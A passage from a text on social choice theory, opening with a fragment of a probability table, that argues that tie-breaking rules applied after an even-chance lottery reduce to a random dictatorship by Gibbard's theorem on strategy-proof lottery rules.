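|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.09 |

These extra rules offer nothing new once an even-chance lottery breaks the remaining ties. In the example, a then wins with probability 0.27 + 0.23/2 + 0.23/2 = 0.5, and b and c each win with probability 0.25, the same as under the uniform random dictatorship.

The same happens with every rule in the last two rows of the table of theorems. A lie that raised a voter's expected utility from the final winner would also raise the expected value of the set, which strategy-proofness rules out. The complete procedure is therefore a unanimous lottery rule that allows no possible gains, and by Gibbard's theorem it is a random dictatorship.
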